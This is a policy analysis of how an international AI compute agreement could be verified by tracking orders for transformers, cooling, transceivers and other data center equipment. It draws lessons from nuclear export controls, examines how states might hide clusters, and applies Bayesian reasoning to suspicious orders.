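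The UN had much stronger powers over Iraq's imports. The UN Sanctions Committee had to review and approve dual-use goods before a supplier could export them, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Suspected WMD-Related Dual-Use Goods and Procurement Transactions*. From 1996, both Iraq and the exporting country had to notify inspectors of such sales, so inspectors had two declarations to compare. The 2015 nuclear deal created a similar channel for Iran. Baker calls this channel the deal's only new monitoring mechanism, since the other measures were mostly standard ones applied more often or at more types of facilities.

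| System | Declaration | End-use check | Confidential data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Exporters apply to their own governments and usually provide the buyer's statement of use | Each government decides | Governments share refusals privately with other members |
| IAEA trade analysis | States under an Additional Protocol report exports of specialized nuclear equipment; companies may volunteer more | Questions to the state, or an inspection | The IAEA restricts access to safeguards information |
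| UN monitoring of Iraq | Iraq and the exporting country both notify inspectors | Inspectors can check goods after arrival | UN reviewers and inspectors receive the details |
| Iran procurement channel | The exporting country submits each proposed sale, with an end-use statement | The IAEA can visit sites using specialized nuclear goods; the exporting country can check dual-use goods | A closed working group reviews proposals |

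Suppliers and governments would share data only if they trusted the recipient to protect it. Baker quotes an IAEA report that found no substantiated case of unauthorized disclosure since 1970, even though the agency held a large amount of information. Data center suppliers might worry more, because a cloud company's orders for the next two years would be very valuable to its competitors.

### How well the nuclear experience applies to data centers

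The civilian market for data center equipment is much larger than the one for centrifuge parts. Only about a dozen countries enrich uranium, so a company that orders centrifuge parts has few possible explanations. Thousands of companies legitimately buy large transformers. Coolant distribution units and 800G transceivers identify a data center more clearly, but declared data centers use them too, so a purchase wouldn't show that a data center was undeclared.

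Data center equipment also has fewer features that reveal its purpose than nuclear equipment does. British experts learned a lot from an inverter's specification, and inspectors in Iraq found machines with special fixtures for holding centrifuge rotors. The small transformers in an AI cluster have no such features. A combination of orders for the same address, such as 48 coolant distribution units and 160,000 transceivers, may be the best equivalent of a revealing specification.

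An even bigger problem is that AI data centers can be built much faster than nuclear facilities. Iraq's uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya was still far from full capacity when the Gulf War began in 1991, after Yugoslav builders had worked on it for four years. xAI converted its Memphis factory into a data center in about five months. Britain took longer than that, about eight months, just to control exports of inverters after it learned of Pakistan's second inquiry. An agreement would need to include legal powers to demand information and inspect sites from the start, because there would be no time to create them after a suspicious order.

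Nuclear export controls have also worked best against countries that could not make the equipment themselves. Libya was trying to import a whole enrichment plant, so intercepting a ship could do serious damage to its program. The US campaign against Pakistan exploited that country's shortage of engineering and managerial skills. China can make nearly all the power, cooling and network equipment for the reference cluster, so foreign suppliers could do little to delay construction. Monitoring there would depend on reports from Chinese factories and inspections to verify those reports.

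A visit to the right building could quickly settle a suspicion about a data center, because thousands of running accelerators are hard to mistake for anything else. This would give verifiers one advantage over nuclear inspectors. The dispute over Iraq's tubes lasted two years partly because no inspectors were in the country for most of that time.

### An illustrative supplier-reporting scheme

The following scheme illustrates how an agreement could use these lessons. No government has proposed it, and the thresholds are rough choices based on the reference cluster. Most are about a tenth of what that cluster would need, so a buyer would have to split an order among more than ten apparently unrelated companies to stay below them.

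| Item | Reporting threshold for one buyer over 12 months | Needed for the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| High-voltage transformers | Any unit of 40 MVA or more | 2 of about 85 MVA |
| Gas turbines, gas engines and fuel cells | 15 MW in total | 150 MW, if it uses captive power |
| Coolant distribution units | 6 MW in total | About 64 MW with GB200s |
| Short-reach transceivers of 800G or faster | 20,000 | 200,000 with H100s |
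| Large, fast switches | 400 | 3,900 with H100s |
| High-bandwidth memory | Every stack | 500,000 with H100s |

The list leaves out small transformers, backup generators and ordinary chillers because they have too many other buyers. Inspectors could still ask for records of those purchases when investigating a particular site.

The supplier would declare each reservation or order within a week, listing the product's model, rating and quantity, and add serial numbers at delivery. The buyer would separately declare the final owner, the exact site and the purpose. As in Iraq, inspectors could then compare two accounts of the same sale. Distributors and companies that build the equipment into larger products would also have to report their own sales. Suppliers would also report serious inquiries they turned down.

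The verifier would add up orders by address, owner and specification. Grouping them by specification could reveal apparently separate customers buying for the same project, like the two whose orders for Iraq's magnet iron included six identical pieces each. Software could compare each declared site with a register of data centers, power stations and factories. It could also check for contradictions like the one in Syria's barite records. For example, a telecom company might claim that 40,000 short-reach transceivers were for links between cities, although such modules reach no more than about 2 kilometers.

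If an order didn't fit its declared use, the buyer would have two weeks to explain. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, inspectors could visit the site a week later. Allowing one week for the supplier's report and another for matching, the visit would take place about five weeks after the order, which is three weeks before delivery even for transceivers that arrive in eight weeks. Inspectors would return after delivery to check serial numbers, and again several months later in case the buyer had moved the equipment, as happened with the Siemens turbines in Crimea. During an investigation, the verifier would warn other suppliers not to fill the same order.

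A separate review team would have to argue for the most plausible innocent explanation and get the technical data needed to test it. For the aluminum tubes, that would have meant getting the rocket's specifications before telling political leaders that the tubes were for centrifuges.

To protect confidentiality, suppliers would send their reports to the verifier, not to other governments or competitors, and the reports would leave out prices. Member governments would see totals for each country and would learn a buyer's name only if the verifier formally opened a case.

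The number of reports looks manageable. With about 63 million fast transceivers shipped in 2026, at most 3,150 buyers could reach the 20,000-module threshold. If coolant distribution units for 24 GW were sold in a year, including spares, at most 4,000 buyers could reach 6 MW. Transformers would create the most work, probably more than 10,000 reports a year worldwide, but most would be for a power station, substation or factory that inspectors could find on a map. For comparison, Baker puts the IAEA's verification budget at about $150 million in 2022.

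Reports from state-owned factories would be the weakest part of the scheme, since the government hiding the cluster could also write the supplier's report. Inspectors would need access to these factories to check reported output against materials, electricity use and shipping records. In China alone, this would mean inspecting dozens of transformer and cooling plants, though inspectors could concentrate on a few plants for high-bandwidth memory.

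## How a buyer could avoid notice, and what traces remain

A reporting scheme for suppliers would catch a builder who openly orders new equipment from abroad, so a builder who knew about the scheme would try to get the equipment another way. Every alternative has drawbacks, and most leave evidence that a verifier could look for.

### Stockpiling before an agreement

A builder can avoid a reporting rule by buying before the rule exists. Governments usually take months or years to negotiate an arms control agreement, which is long enough to order most of what a cluster needs. No supplier would have to report those orders, so purchase reports would give the verifier no warning. Once the agreement took effect, a builder who worked as fast as xAI did in Memphis could install the stored equipment in about five months.

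Most of the equipment keeps well. The storage lives in the next table are rough figures from ordinary engineering practice.

| Item | Storage life | What limits its later use |
|---|---|---|
| High-voltage transformers | Decades, if the owner keeps moisture out | Voltages have to suit the eventual site |
| Turbines and generators | Years, with dry air and regular checks | Seals and fuel systems age |
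| Chillers and coolant distribution units | Several years | Seals dry out, and connections have to fit the servers |
| Switches and transceivers | Several years | Port speeds have to match the accelerators |
| Accelerators | Several years | Newer chips need less electricity for the same work |
| Batteries | Months to a few years | They lose capacity even when nobody uses them |

A builder who bought a complete cluster at once would avoid most of the mismatches, because switches that suit H100s in 2026 will still suit the same H100s in 2030. The main exception is batteries, which the builder would have to buy late or keep replacing.

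Stored chips lose value as better ones appear, but an agreement could slow this loss. Parshall puts growth in computing power per dollar at 37% a year today and uses 6% for a world with strict limits on AI. After three years, new chips would provide 2.6 times as much computing power per dollar as the stored ones at today's rate, but only 1.2 times as much at the slower rate.

Better training methods also make old chips more useful. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that if training a model took 10,000 H100s in 2022, training the same model two years later would take only about 1,000. Parshall assumes this progress would slow to 50% a year under an agreement. Even at that rate, after three years 100,000 stored H100s could do training that would have taken about 340,000 at the start.

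The main cost of stockpiling is the money tied up in idle chips. The servers for the reference cluster cost more than $4 billion, so leaving them in boxes for three years would cost about $600 million at 5% interest. That would deter most companies but not a determined government.

The best countermeasure is to take an inventory when the agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under monitoring by being declared at that point. The parties could also declare their large transformers, turbines, coolant distribution units and fast network equipment, including anything in storage. Inspectors would then compare the declarations with manufacturers' past sales.

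For chips, Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors could check a limited sample of sales records instead of reading all of them. A formula that Parshall uses for hidden sites shows which kinds of equipment this would work for. If S items are missing out of N, the number of random checks that gives a chance g of finding at least one missing item is:

checks = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)]

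The United States needed the equivalent of roughly 900 transformers of 85 MVA in 2025. If two of them were missing, inspectors would have to check about 700 to have a 95% chance of finding one, so they might as well check them all. If 200,000 of 63 million fast transceivers were missing, about 950 random checks would give the same chance. But finding one missing transceiver proves little unless operators must document every broken module they discard.

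The sales records would have to go back several years. A transformer that arrived just before the agreement might have been on order for two and a half years, and the buyer may have stored it for longer. The parties should also choose a starting date before negotiations became public, since a rush to buy would begin then. A verifier would struggle to spot such a rush in national totals while sales to data centers are growing as fast as they did in 2026.

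### Repurposed factories and crypto mines

A builder can skip the purchases with the longest waits by putting a cluster inside a factory that already has a large power supply. Aluminum smelters, steel mills and refineries already have substations, and some also have generators, so the cluster may not need a main transformer, high-voltage switchgear or a new grid connection.

Parshall's estimate of about fifty suitable industrial sites in the United States starts from a training run of 10^27 arithmetic operations. This is the highest limit on training in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The builder has about two years to finish the run before it stops being worthwhile:

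chips = 10^27 operations ÷ (1,979 trillion operations per second × 40% utilization × 740 days) ≈ 20,000 H100s

That cluster is a fifth the size of the reference cluster and would draw 32 MW, including cooling. Parshall assumes that a factory can hide an extra load of up to a fifth of its own, so the host factory would need a load of at least about 150 MW.

The one-fifth rule is approximate. Parshall tested a very simple check on 804 electricity meters, most of them on campuses, by adding the load of a 16-chip cluster to each. The check flagged any meter whose monthly use rose by at least 20% and stayed high for six months. It missed an estimated 17 to 26% of the clusters that are detectable under the rule. Better methods would miss fewer, but the list of possible hosts is probably longer than fifty.

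A factory could also free up power for a cluster by cutting its own production. A host that normally draws 150 MW could run the whole reference cluster this way, but it would have to give up nearly all its output. Smelting a tonne of aluminum takes about 14.5 MWh, so a smelter would lose about 90,000 tonnes of production a year, worth about $225 million at $2,500 a tonne. It would also buy about 175,000 fewer tonnes a year of alumina, the refined ore that smelters use. A verifier could check shipping and sales records for both changes.

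If a site generates its own power, the local utility might not notice the extra load. Parshall points out that such a site would have to sell less electricity or make less of its product to free up 32 MW. In the United States, the grid operator meters the electricity that a factory sells, and power plants report their generation every month. Production statistics and emissions reports would show a fall in output.

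The builder still has to buy most of the equipment inside the building. A smelter turns most of its power into direct current for its furnaces, at voltages that servers can't use, and much of its heat escapes through the roof. On the assumptions used for the reference cluster, 20,000 H100s would need:

- 12 to 14 small transformers and their switchboards
- about 16 large air-cooled chillers, or other equipment that can remove 25 MW of heat
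- about 780 large switches and 40,000 transceivers

Network equipment is the best evidence of a cluster in a converted factory. A refinery's cooling towers could remove some of the cluster's heat, but a refinery would have no use for 40,000 short-reach transceivers. Both network orders would also be about twice the thresholds in the illustrative reporting scheme.

Crypto mines would be easier to convert. They already have rows of small transformers and ventilation for thousands of machines, and they run at a steady load day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. That averages about 75 MW per mine, so two average mines could power the reference cluster. The largest have up to 500 MW. Parshall leaves mines out of the estimate by assuming that their owners would have to declare them. That assumption would fail under an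 agreement that covered only AI data centers. Mining machines need little bandwidth, so a large order of fast switches for a mine would be very suspicious.

Inspectors could visit all fifty American factories every year, but other countries would be harder to cover. China smelts more than half of the world's aluminum, and many of its smelters draw several hundred megawatts each. It would have many more factories that could hide a data center than the United States, and foreign inspectors would need permission to enter them.

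### Diverted orders

A company with declared data centers can order more equipment than they need and send the surplus to a hidden one. If the owner of a site like Stargate Abilene, with 824 MW of IT power, ordered 15% more power and cooling equipment than it needed, the surplus would be enough for the reference cluster. The supplier would see a familiar customer and a genuine address, and a 15% surplus would look normal because data centers buy spares.

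A buyer could order more equipment than a declared site needs and divert the extra units to a hidden one. This costs little more than the equipment itself, but the diverted units would be missing from the declared site. Inspectors with the serial numbers could ask to see every unit, including the spares. They would have to count soon after delivery, before the owner could claim that the missing units had broken.

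The Siemens turbines that Russia moved to Crimea are the best-documented diversion of comparable equipment. The customer had confirmed in writing several times that the turbines would not go there, according to Fox Business' *Germany's Siemens says Russia sent turbines to Crimea*. The Jordan Times relayed a German magazine's report that President Putin had personally promised the same to a German minister in September 2016. The Council of the European Union (2017) later sanctioned a Russian deputy energy minister for sharing responsibility for the decision to transfer the turbines. End-use declarations are therefore of little value when the government backing them takes part in the diversion.

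The Russian buyer may also have used bankruptcy to escape its contract. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group reports one commentator's claim that the bankruptcy was meant to put the turbines up for sale, so that a new owner could ignore the promises made to Siemens. This is only an allegation, but a buyer could escape a reporting agreement this way unless the agreement attached the duty to report to the equipment, so that each new owner took it on.

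A seller's employees may know more about an order than the paperwork shows. German prosecutors charged five people, one of whom still worked for Siemens, with helping to export the turbines, worth €111 million, while knowing that the equipment would end up in Crimea (Reuters' *Germany charges five with helping illegal turbine sales to Crimea* (2024)). A Hamburg court ordered a trial for two and found too little evidence against the other three, and prosecutors appealed the ruling (Duane Morris' *Germany* (2025)). If the charges are true, a verifier can't rely on a supplier's staff to question a suspicious order.

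UNIAN's *Siemens turbines delivered to Crimea despite sanctions* cites a person close to the project who told Reuters that workers had unloaded two of the turbines at the port of Sevastopol. That was about a year after Siemens delivered them. Few dockworkers would notice a pallet of transceivers, and a cluster could be running well within a year.

Siemens afterward adopted procedures that an agreement could copy. In its 2017 statement, Siemens said it would ship power equipment to Russia only after confirming that the customer could install it at the agreed site. Its own staff would control the delivery and set the equipment on its foundation. This works for turbines and large transformers, which need a foundation and specialist installers, but it would be impractical for transceivers, which a technician plugs in by hand.

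A builder could bypass manufacturers by buying used equipment, such as transformers from a closed factory, chillers from a dealer, or the whole electrical system of a bankrupt crypto mine. Used equipment is usually cheaper and available sooner, but it fails more often and rarely comes in matching sets. Moving a large used transformer by road normally requires a permit. Owners would have to report resales and scrapping as well as purchases, or the register's records of older units would gradually go out of date.

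Front companies can hide the buyer's name, as they did for Iraq, but shortages make them less useful. A new company with no track record usually has to wait longer or pay more than an established customer. It may also have to put down a large deposit, which leaves a bank record.

### Domestic supply

Purchases are hardest to detect in a country that makes most of its own equipment, as China does. Buying at home has few drawbacks for a state beyond some loss of quality, and it removes nearly all the evidence that outsiders could collect. They would have to rely on changes in the country's imports, products it stops exporting, and information its own people reveal.

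Missing exports might reveal a large program, although imports of parts such as bushings and lasers would not give away a single cluster. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, predict that American buyers will face increasingly long waits for Chinese transformers and generators as China quietly diverts them to its own data centers. They admit in a footnote that buyers would blame the delays on high demand, competing rush orders or shipping problems. Longer waits could also mean that China is obstructing a rival rather than supplying a hidden site. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the same report warns that China might withhold parts for damaged American data centers for this purpose.

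The size of the program matters more than either explanation. InnoLight alone could make the reference cluster's transceivers in about three days, and no customer would notice a delay that short. A hundred such clusters would need 20 million transceivers, almost a third of world shipments in 2026, and foreign buyers would certainly notice that. A verifier could rule out high demand as the cause of a delay by comparing suppliers. If Chinese transformers arrived six months late while similar Korean and Mexican ones came on time, the cause would probably be in China.

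Insiders are the best remaining source of evidence. Baker and colleagues say the value of whistleblower programs depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden site has a 0.1% chance per year of telling a verifier, independently of the others. With 500 such people, there is a 39% chance that at least one tells a verifier within a year, and with 2,000 the chance is 86%. If fear of punishment cut each person's chance to 0.01%, the chance with 2,000 people would fall to 18%.

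Those numbers are only illustrative, and many workers who handle the equipment wouldn't count as insiders. A technician who tests a transformer has no reason to know that it will power a hidden cluster. Whistleblower programs should therefore also ask factory workers about orders with no customer name or a false destination. Workers could recognize such orders without knowing what the equipment was for.

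The main countermeasure is access to the factories. A state could refuse, but Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption would be fair only if the agreement had specified the right of access. Otherwise a government could reasonably say it was protecting ordinary trade secrets.

### Splitting a cluster into small sites

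A builder can also keep every order small by training one model at many sites that only occasionally exchange updates. The next table uses Parshall's estimates to show what a builder would need to finish the run of 10^27 operations in two years. The inspection figures are the number of random visits a year needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one site in those two years. The figures for a single site, and the host counts for 2,048 and 128 chips, are calculated from Parshall's formula and results.

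| Chips per site | Power per site | Sites | Possible US hosts | Random inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 32 MW | 1 | About 50 | 24 |
| 2,048 | 3.3 MW | 12 | About 700 | 77 |
| 128 | 0.2 MW | 174 | About 21,000 | 181 |
| 16 | 26 kW | 1,313 | About 235,000 | 267 |

Splitting helps the builder because the number of possible hosts grows faster than the number of sites. But even in the last row, fewer than 300 visits a year would probably find at least one site. These figures assume that inspectors know the size of the sites and never overlook one. If they didn't know the size, they would need about 800 visits, and if they overlooked half of the sites they visited, they would need twice as many.

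Small training runs are much harder to detect. A run of 10^25 operations would need only 13 sites with 16 chips each, and finding one would take about 24,000 inspections a year. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency does about 30,000 a year. Some proposals would prohibit even smaller runs.

Purchases would reveal very little about the smallest sites. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, and Parshall expects the host to need a second air conditioner. A site with 2,048 chips would need only about two small transformers and two large chillers. Splitting the chips among small sites also reduces the total order for network equipment.

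Small sites need more people, however. Parshall estimates that a technician has to visit each 16-chip site about once a year, so 1,313 sites would need about 25 visits a week. Every site also needs a willing host, and electricians or internet installers may notice something odd. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. Sites that stayed below that limit could hold only a smaller model, which takes more computation to train to the same standard, so the run would need almost 34,000 sites.

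Crypto mining shows that small sites can escape a government that is looking for them. Parshall cites the head of Iran's state grid company, who said the authorities had seized 240,000 mining machines in three years. A deputy estimated that about 700,000 more were still running and drawing about 2,000 MW, enough to power 13 reference clusters. China banned mining in 2021, and its recorded share of the world's Bitcoin computing fell to almost nothing that August but was back at 22% in September.

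An AI developer would find this harder to copy, because the sites of a training run have to exchange updates and a verifier would be trying to count their chips. Mining machines work independently, and nobody tracked their sale. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a developer who wants medium-sized sites could more easily use existing data centers. Roughly 500 have a capacity above 10 MW, and many could take a group of 5,000 accelerators without new power equipment. Inspectors should therefore look at ordinary data centers as well as factories.

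### Underwater and underground sites

A buyer who puts a data center underwater doesn't need to buy chillers or cooling towers, and the data center would be very hard to find once it was running. Teague and colleagues calculate that satellites would probably miss the warm water above it in most open coastal areas. An underwater microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 km of the data center to detect it, which usually means inside the country's territorial waters.

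But the builder would have to replace common equipment with very rare equipment. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 75 to 100 capsules, each drawing 2 MW, more than any verified underwater capsule has drawn. They assume that 20 to 30 shipyards worldwide could build the hulls. Highlander, the only company running commercial underwater data centers, eventually wants 100 modules off the Chinese island of Hainan, about as many as the hidden cluster would need. It installed its second commercial module there in February 2025.

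The capsules also need a power cable from the shore, and only a few ships, owned by a small number of known companies, can lay one. Commercial ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, and radar satellites can spot a ship whose transponder is off. A verifier could track all of these ships, which would be impossible with the trucks that deliver chillers.

Teague and colleagues warn that this check could miss a cable laid before the agreement or as part of a normal commercial project. Maintenance might still reveal the site. At the interruption rate of the Meta training run they cite, 100,000 H100s would be interrupted about every half hour. Many network faults need hands-on repairs, so the builder would have to keep lifting capsules out of the water or buy a lot of spare capacity.

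Underground sites are more practical. Teague and colleagues mention old mines and excavated caverns, where technicians can reach the servers and the construction can pass for mining. But the heat still has to reach the surface, and 125 MW of cooling equipment would be a strange purchase for a mine that produced very little.

The cheapest way to hide a data center may be to put it in an ordinary industrial building, where daily equipment deliveries and the presence of staff seem normal. Once inside, inspectors may recognize it more easily than they would an underwater site, but they would first need a reason to choose that building from among thousands.

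### Which methods work together

A builder who both stockpiles equipment and repurposes a factory would have almost nothing to order after the agreement begins, because the factory provides the substation and the stockpile provides the equipment the factory lacks. To detect this, the verifier would have to either find a gap in old sales records or notice a change at the factory.

Stockpiling chips works less well with methods that depend on a small power supply, because older chips need a larger host or more sites. Aging chips are also a poor choice for an underwater site, where repairs are difficult. Buying newer chips after the agreement would solve both problems but expose the builder to chip tracking.

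Splitting a hidden project across many sites makes it harder to keep secret. Twelve sites need twelve hosts and twelve sets of false records, and one informer or one inspection could expose the whole project. Diverting equipment from one declared data center also becomes riskier, because the equipment has to go to many addresses. These risks are smaller for a state that owns all the hosts than for a company.

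A builder who combines methods also has to escape every check that applies to them. Suppose that an audit of past sales has a 30% chance of finding the stockpile and that inspections have a 50% chance of finding the converted factory. If the two chances are independent, the builder escapes both 35% of the time. Parshall gives a condition for when cheating is worthwhile:

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

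The chance of being caught here is 65%. If the penalty is as large as the gain, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of being caught is below 50%, so a rational government would comply. If the penalty is half the gain, that threshold rises to 67%, and cheating is just worthwhile. A government that expects an enormous advantage from AI might therefore accept a high risk of being caught.

A state could defeat purchase monitoring most completely by stockpiling equipment from its own factories and installing it in its own aluminum smelter. Foreign suppliers would have no record of the equipment, and the state could falsify its own records. The verifier would have to rely on shortfalls in the smelter's aluminum output, informers, and the right to inspect the smelter.

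## How much a suspicious order should change the estimate that a hidden site exists

A verifier who screens orders will miss some hidden sites and flag many honest buyers. How seriously to take a flagged order depends on the screen's accuracy and on how rare covert orders are. Their rarity is easy to forget, but it usually matters more than the screen's accuracy.

### The rule for revising an estimate

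Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 10% chance, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. In words, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hidden site exists than if it does not:

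posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Theorem for Prediction*, an article published by the CIA, shortens this to R = P × L. With H for "a hidden site exists" and E for the evidence, the full version is:

P(H | E) ÷ P(not H | E) = [P(H) ÷ P(not H)] × [P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H)]

Another CIA article, *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, says the theorem suits strategic warning because analysts there mainly compare two possibilities, such as an imminent attack and no attack. A verifier looking for a hidden data center has a similar problem, because the site either exists or doesn't.

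### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose that buyers place 5,000 orders a year that match what a hidden cluster would need, and that one of them is covert. A screen flags 90% of covert orders and 1% of the rest.

The likelihood ratio is 90% ÷ 1% = 90, so a flag multiplies the odds that an order is covert by 90. The prior odds are only 1 to 4,999, so the posterior odds are 90 to 4,999, or a chance of 1.8%. Each year, the screen would flag about 50 innocent orders and have a 90% chance of flagging the covert one.

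Now suppose the verifier has a second signal with the same error rates, independent of the screen. Independent means that an innocent order that triggers the screen is no more likely than any other innocent order to trigger the second signal. The verifier can then multiply the odds by 90 again, which gives 8,100 to 4,999, or a 62% chance that an order with both signals is covert.

| Independent signals required | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the covert order | Chance that a flagged order is covert | Chance that a hidden site exists, starting from 10% |
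|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 90% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 81% | 62% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.005 | 73% | 99.3% | 94% |

The fourth column assumes that a covert order exists. The last column, without that assumption, gives the probability the verifier should assign to a hidden site after finding at least one order with the required signals, starting from an estimate of 10% at the beginning of the year. Finding an order with one signal shouldn't change the estimate, because the screen flags about 50 of those a year whether or not a hidden site exists. Finding an order with two signals only doubles it, because an innocent order triggers both about every other year.

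### Where the numbers would come from

The Nuclear Threat Initiative and C4ADS spent two years on a pilot project to show that machine learning and public records could help detect nuclear proliferation, according to C4ADS's *Signals in the Noise* (2021). To use similar screening to find hidden data centers, a verifier would have to estimate its error rates and choose a prior probability that a hidden site exists.

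The screen's error rates are easier to measure. *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* suggests replaying past crises using only the evidence that analysts had before the outcome was known. A verifier could do the same by running the screen on the orders for a known data center, xAI's Memphis site, and on those for a few hundred factories. This test would probably overstate how often the screen catches hidden sites, because xAI was not trying to evade one.

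No such test exists for the prior, the probability that a hidden site exists before the suspicious order is considered. Two published estimates help show how many chips a hidden site could hold, but not how likely it is that somebody has built one. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could together locate 98.5% of existing chips. If that held worldwide, about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would be missing, enough for three reference clusters.

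Two analysts with different priors could look at the same order and reasonably disagree about whether a hidden site exists. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise a 1% prior to 9%, but a 50% prior to 91%. If each analyst writes down a prior before seeing the evidence, they can tell whether they disagree about how strong the evidence is or about how likely the country was to have a hidden site beforehand.

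The arithmetic can also make guesses look more precise than they are. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, a CIA account of three projects that used the method, reports many limitations and reservations. The most complex project, on the Middle East, gave the least satisfying results.

### Why signals are often not independent

A new data center needs transformers, generators and chillers, so a covert builder who orders one will probably order the others. But a new chip factory or pharmaceutical plant also needs all three, so a large cooling order is not surprising from an innocent buyer who has already ordered large transformers.

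For signals that may be related, the verifier has to ask how much the new one adds to what is already known:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for the transformer order × ratio for the cooling order, given the transformer order

Suppose the screen in the example flags transformer orders, and that 40% of the innocent buyers it flags and 90% of covert builders also place a suspicious cooling order. The cooling order then has a likelihood ratio of 2.25, and the chance that the buyer is covert rises only from 1.8% to 3.9%. An analyst who treated the signals as independent would use a ratio of 90 and report 62%. CIA analysts made a related mistake with Iraq's aluminum tubes when they counted other ambiguous purchases as confirmation.

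A large order for fast transceivers from the same buyer would add much more, because few factories would also place one.

### Mismatch and volume

An order can be suspicious because it is large or because it doesn't fit its destination. A mismatch is usually much better evidence, because an honest company may have many reasons to buy a lot of transceivers but few reasons to send them to a place with no data center.

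Suppose again that one of 5,000 orders is covert, this time counting only orders for fast transceivers. The percentages are invented.

| Signal | Share of covert orders | Share of innocent orders | Likelihood ratio | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order for more than 40,000 modules | 80% | 20% | 4 | 1,000 |
| Delivery to an address with no declared data center | 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 25 |

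An address mismatch catches fewer covert orders than a size threshold does, because a careful builder would name a declared site and divert the modules later. But it produces a fortieth as many false alarms. It should also stay useful for longer. As AI companies grow, more innocent orders will exceed any fixed size, but there is no reason to expect a larger share of them to go to strange addresses.

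Most false alarms would probably come from distributors' warehouses, companies that assemble racks for others, and new data centers that are missing from the register. A verifier could avoid many of these alarms by asking for the final destination as well as the delivery address, and updating the register every week.

The same reasoning applies to the buyer's stated purpose for the equipment. Baker and colleagues propose "sanity checks" on whether an organization's claimed activities make sense given its goals. They give the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion of computing for weather simulations. A mine that orders liquid cooling for 50 racks would fail a similar check.

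### The case for watching many suppliers

A hidden cluster needs equipment from many companies, and any of them might report it. If n suppliers each have an independent chance p of reporting, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 20 suppliers each have an independent 10% chance of detecting a hidden site, the chance that at least one does is 88%. A verifier could therefore get good coverage from suppliers that are individually unreliable. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that detection methods in general work better together if they are independent.

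The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Situation | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 20 independent suppliers, 10% each | 88% |
| 5 independent suppliers, 10% each | 41% |
| 20 independent suppliers that know little about the project, 1% each | 18% |
| 20 suppliers whose common owner decides for all of them, 10% | 10% |

Secrecy lowers each supplier's chance of noticing anything. Baker and colleagues include supplier staff among the people who could know about a hidden site, but warn that a violator might confine the work to a small, well-vetted group under surveillance. Shared control of suppliers weakens detection more, because adding suppliers then doesn't raise the chance of detection. Twenty state-owned factories that obey one ministry are in effect a single supplier, and a law that punishes disclosure could have nearly the same effect on private ones.

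A verifier can restore some independence by speaking to employees directly. Baker and colleagues suggest having companies regularly send relevant staff to a building that the verifier has secured. If every visit lasts the same amount of time, the employer can't tell who reported something. Sending everyone would be impractical at a company the size of the chip maker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees, but far fewer people handle orders at a transformer factory.

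More suppliers also mean more false reports. If each of the 20 has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting an innocent project, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. Receiving at least one report from the group therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 5. Two or more reports are much stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 36, because 61% of covert projects would produce them but only 1.7% of innocent ones would. These figures again assume that suppliers report independently, which is not true if two have heard the same rumor. Rewards for informants could also encourage false allegations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators can confirm a report.

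### Gladstone AI's market-wide signal

A verifier could also look for signs of a hidden program across the whole market. In April 2025, Harris and Harris, the founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, predicted longer waits for Chinese equipment and wrote that these would be a sign that China was "quietly diverting components to its own facilities". They noted that China had announced a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI infrastructure within days of OpenAI's Stargate announcement, and argued that it was unlikely to supply American competitors first.

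The reasoning about China's motives is plausible, but longer waits for transformers would be very weak evidence that China was acting on those motives. Transformers were already scarce worldwide, and Harris and Harris describe supply chains as badly strained, with many critical components on back order for years. Anthropic notes that US electricity demand grew by less than 1% a year for two decades and that AI now seems to be causing growth several times faster. The transformer shortage would lengthen waits whether or not China diverted anything.

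Suppose that delivery waits had a 95% chance of lengthening if China was diverting equipment and a 90% chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio would be 1.06, so an analyst who started with a 20% estimate of diversion should raise it to 21% if waits lengthened.

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a guide for intelligence analysts, recommends making a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst then looks for evidence with high "diagnosticity", which is evidence that helps tell the explanations apart. The next table applies this method to Chinese equipment.

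| Observation | Hidden Chinese program | Openly declared Chinese data centers | Worldwide shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer waits for Chinese equipment | Likely if the program is very large | Likely | Likely |
| Longer waits from Chinese suppliers only | Likely if the program is very large | Likely | Unlikely |
| Chinese factories make much more than exports and declared projects account for | Likely if the program is very large | Unlikely | Unlikely |

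Comparing Chinese suppliers with foreign ones therefore can't distinguish a hidden program from declared data centers. Harris and Harris were writing about a race with no agreement in force, so the Chinese facilities they had in mind did not need to be secret. Only the last row points to undeclared sites, and a verifier would need access to Chinese factory records to observe it.

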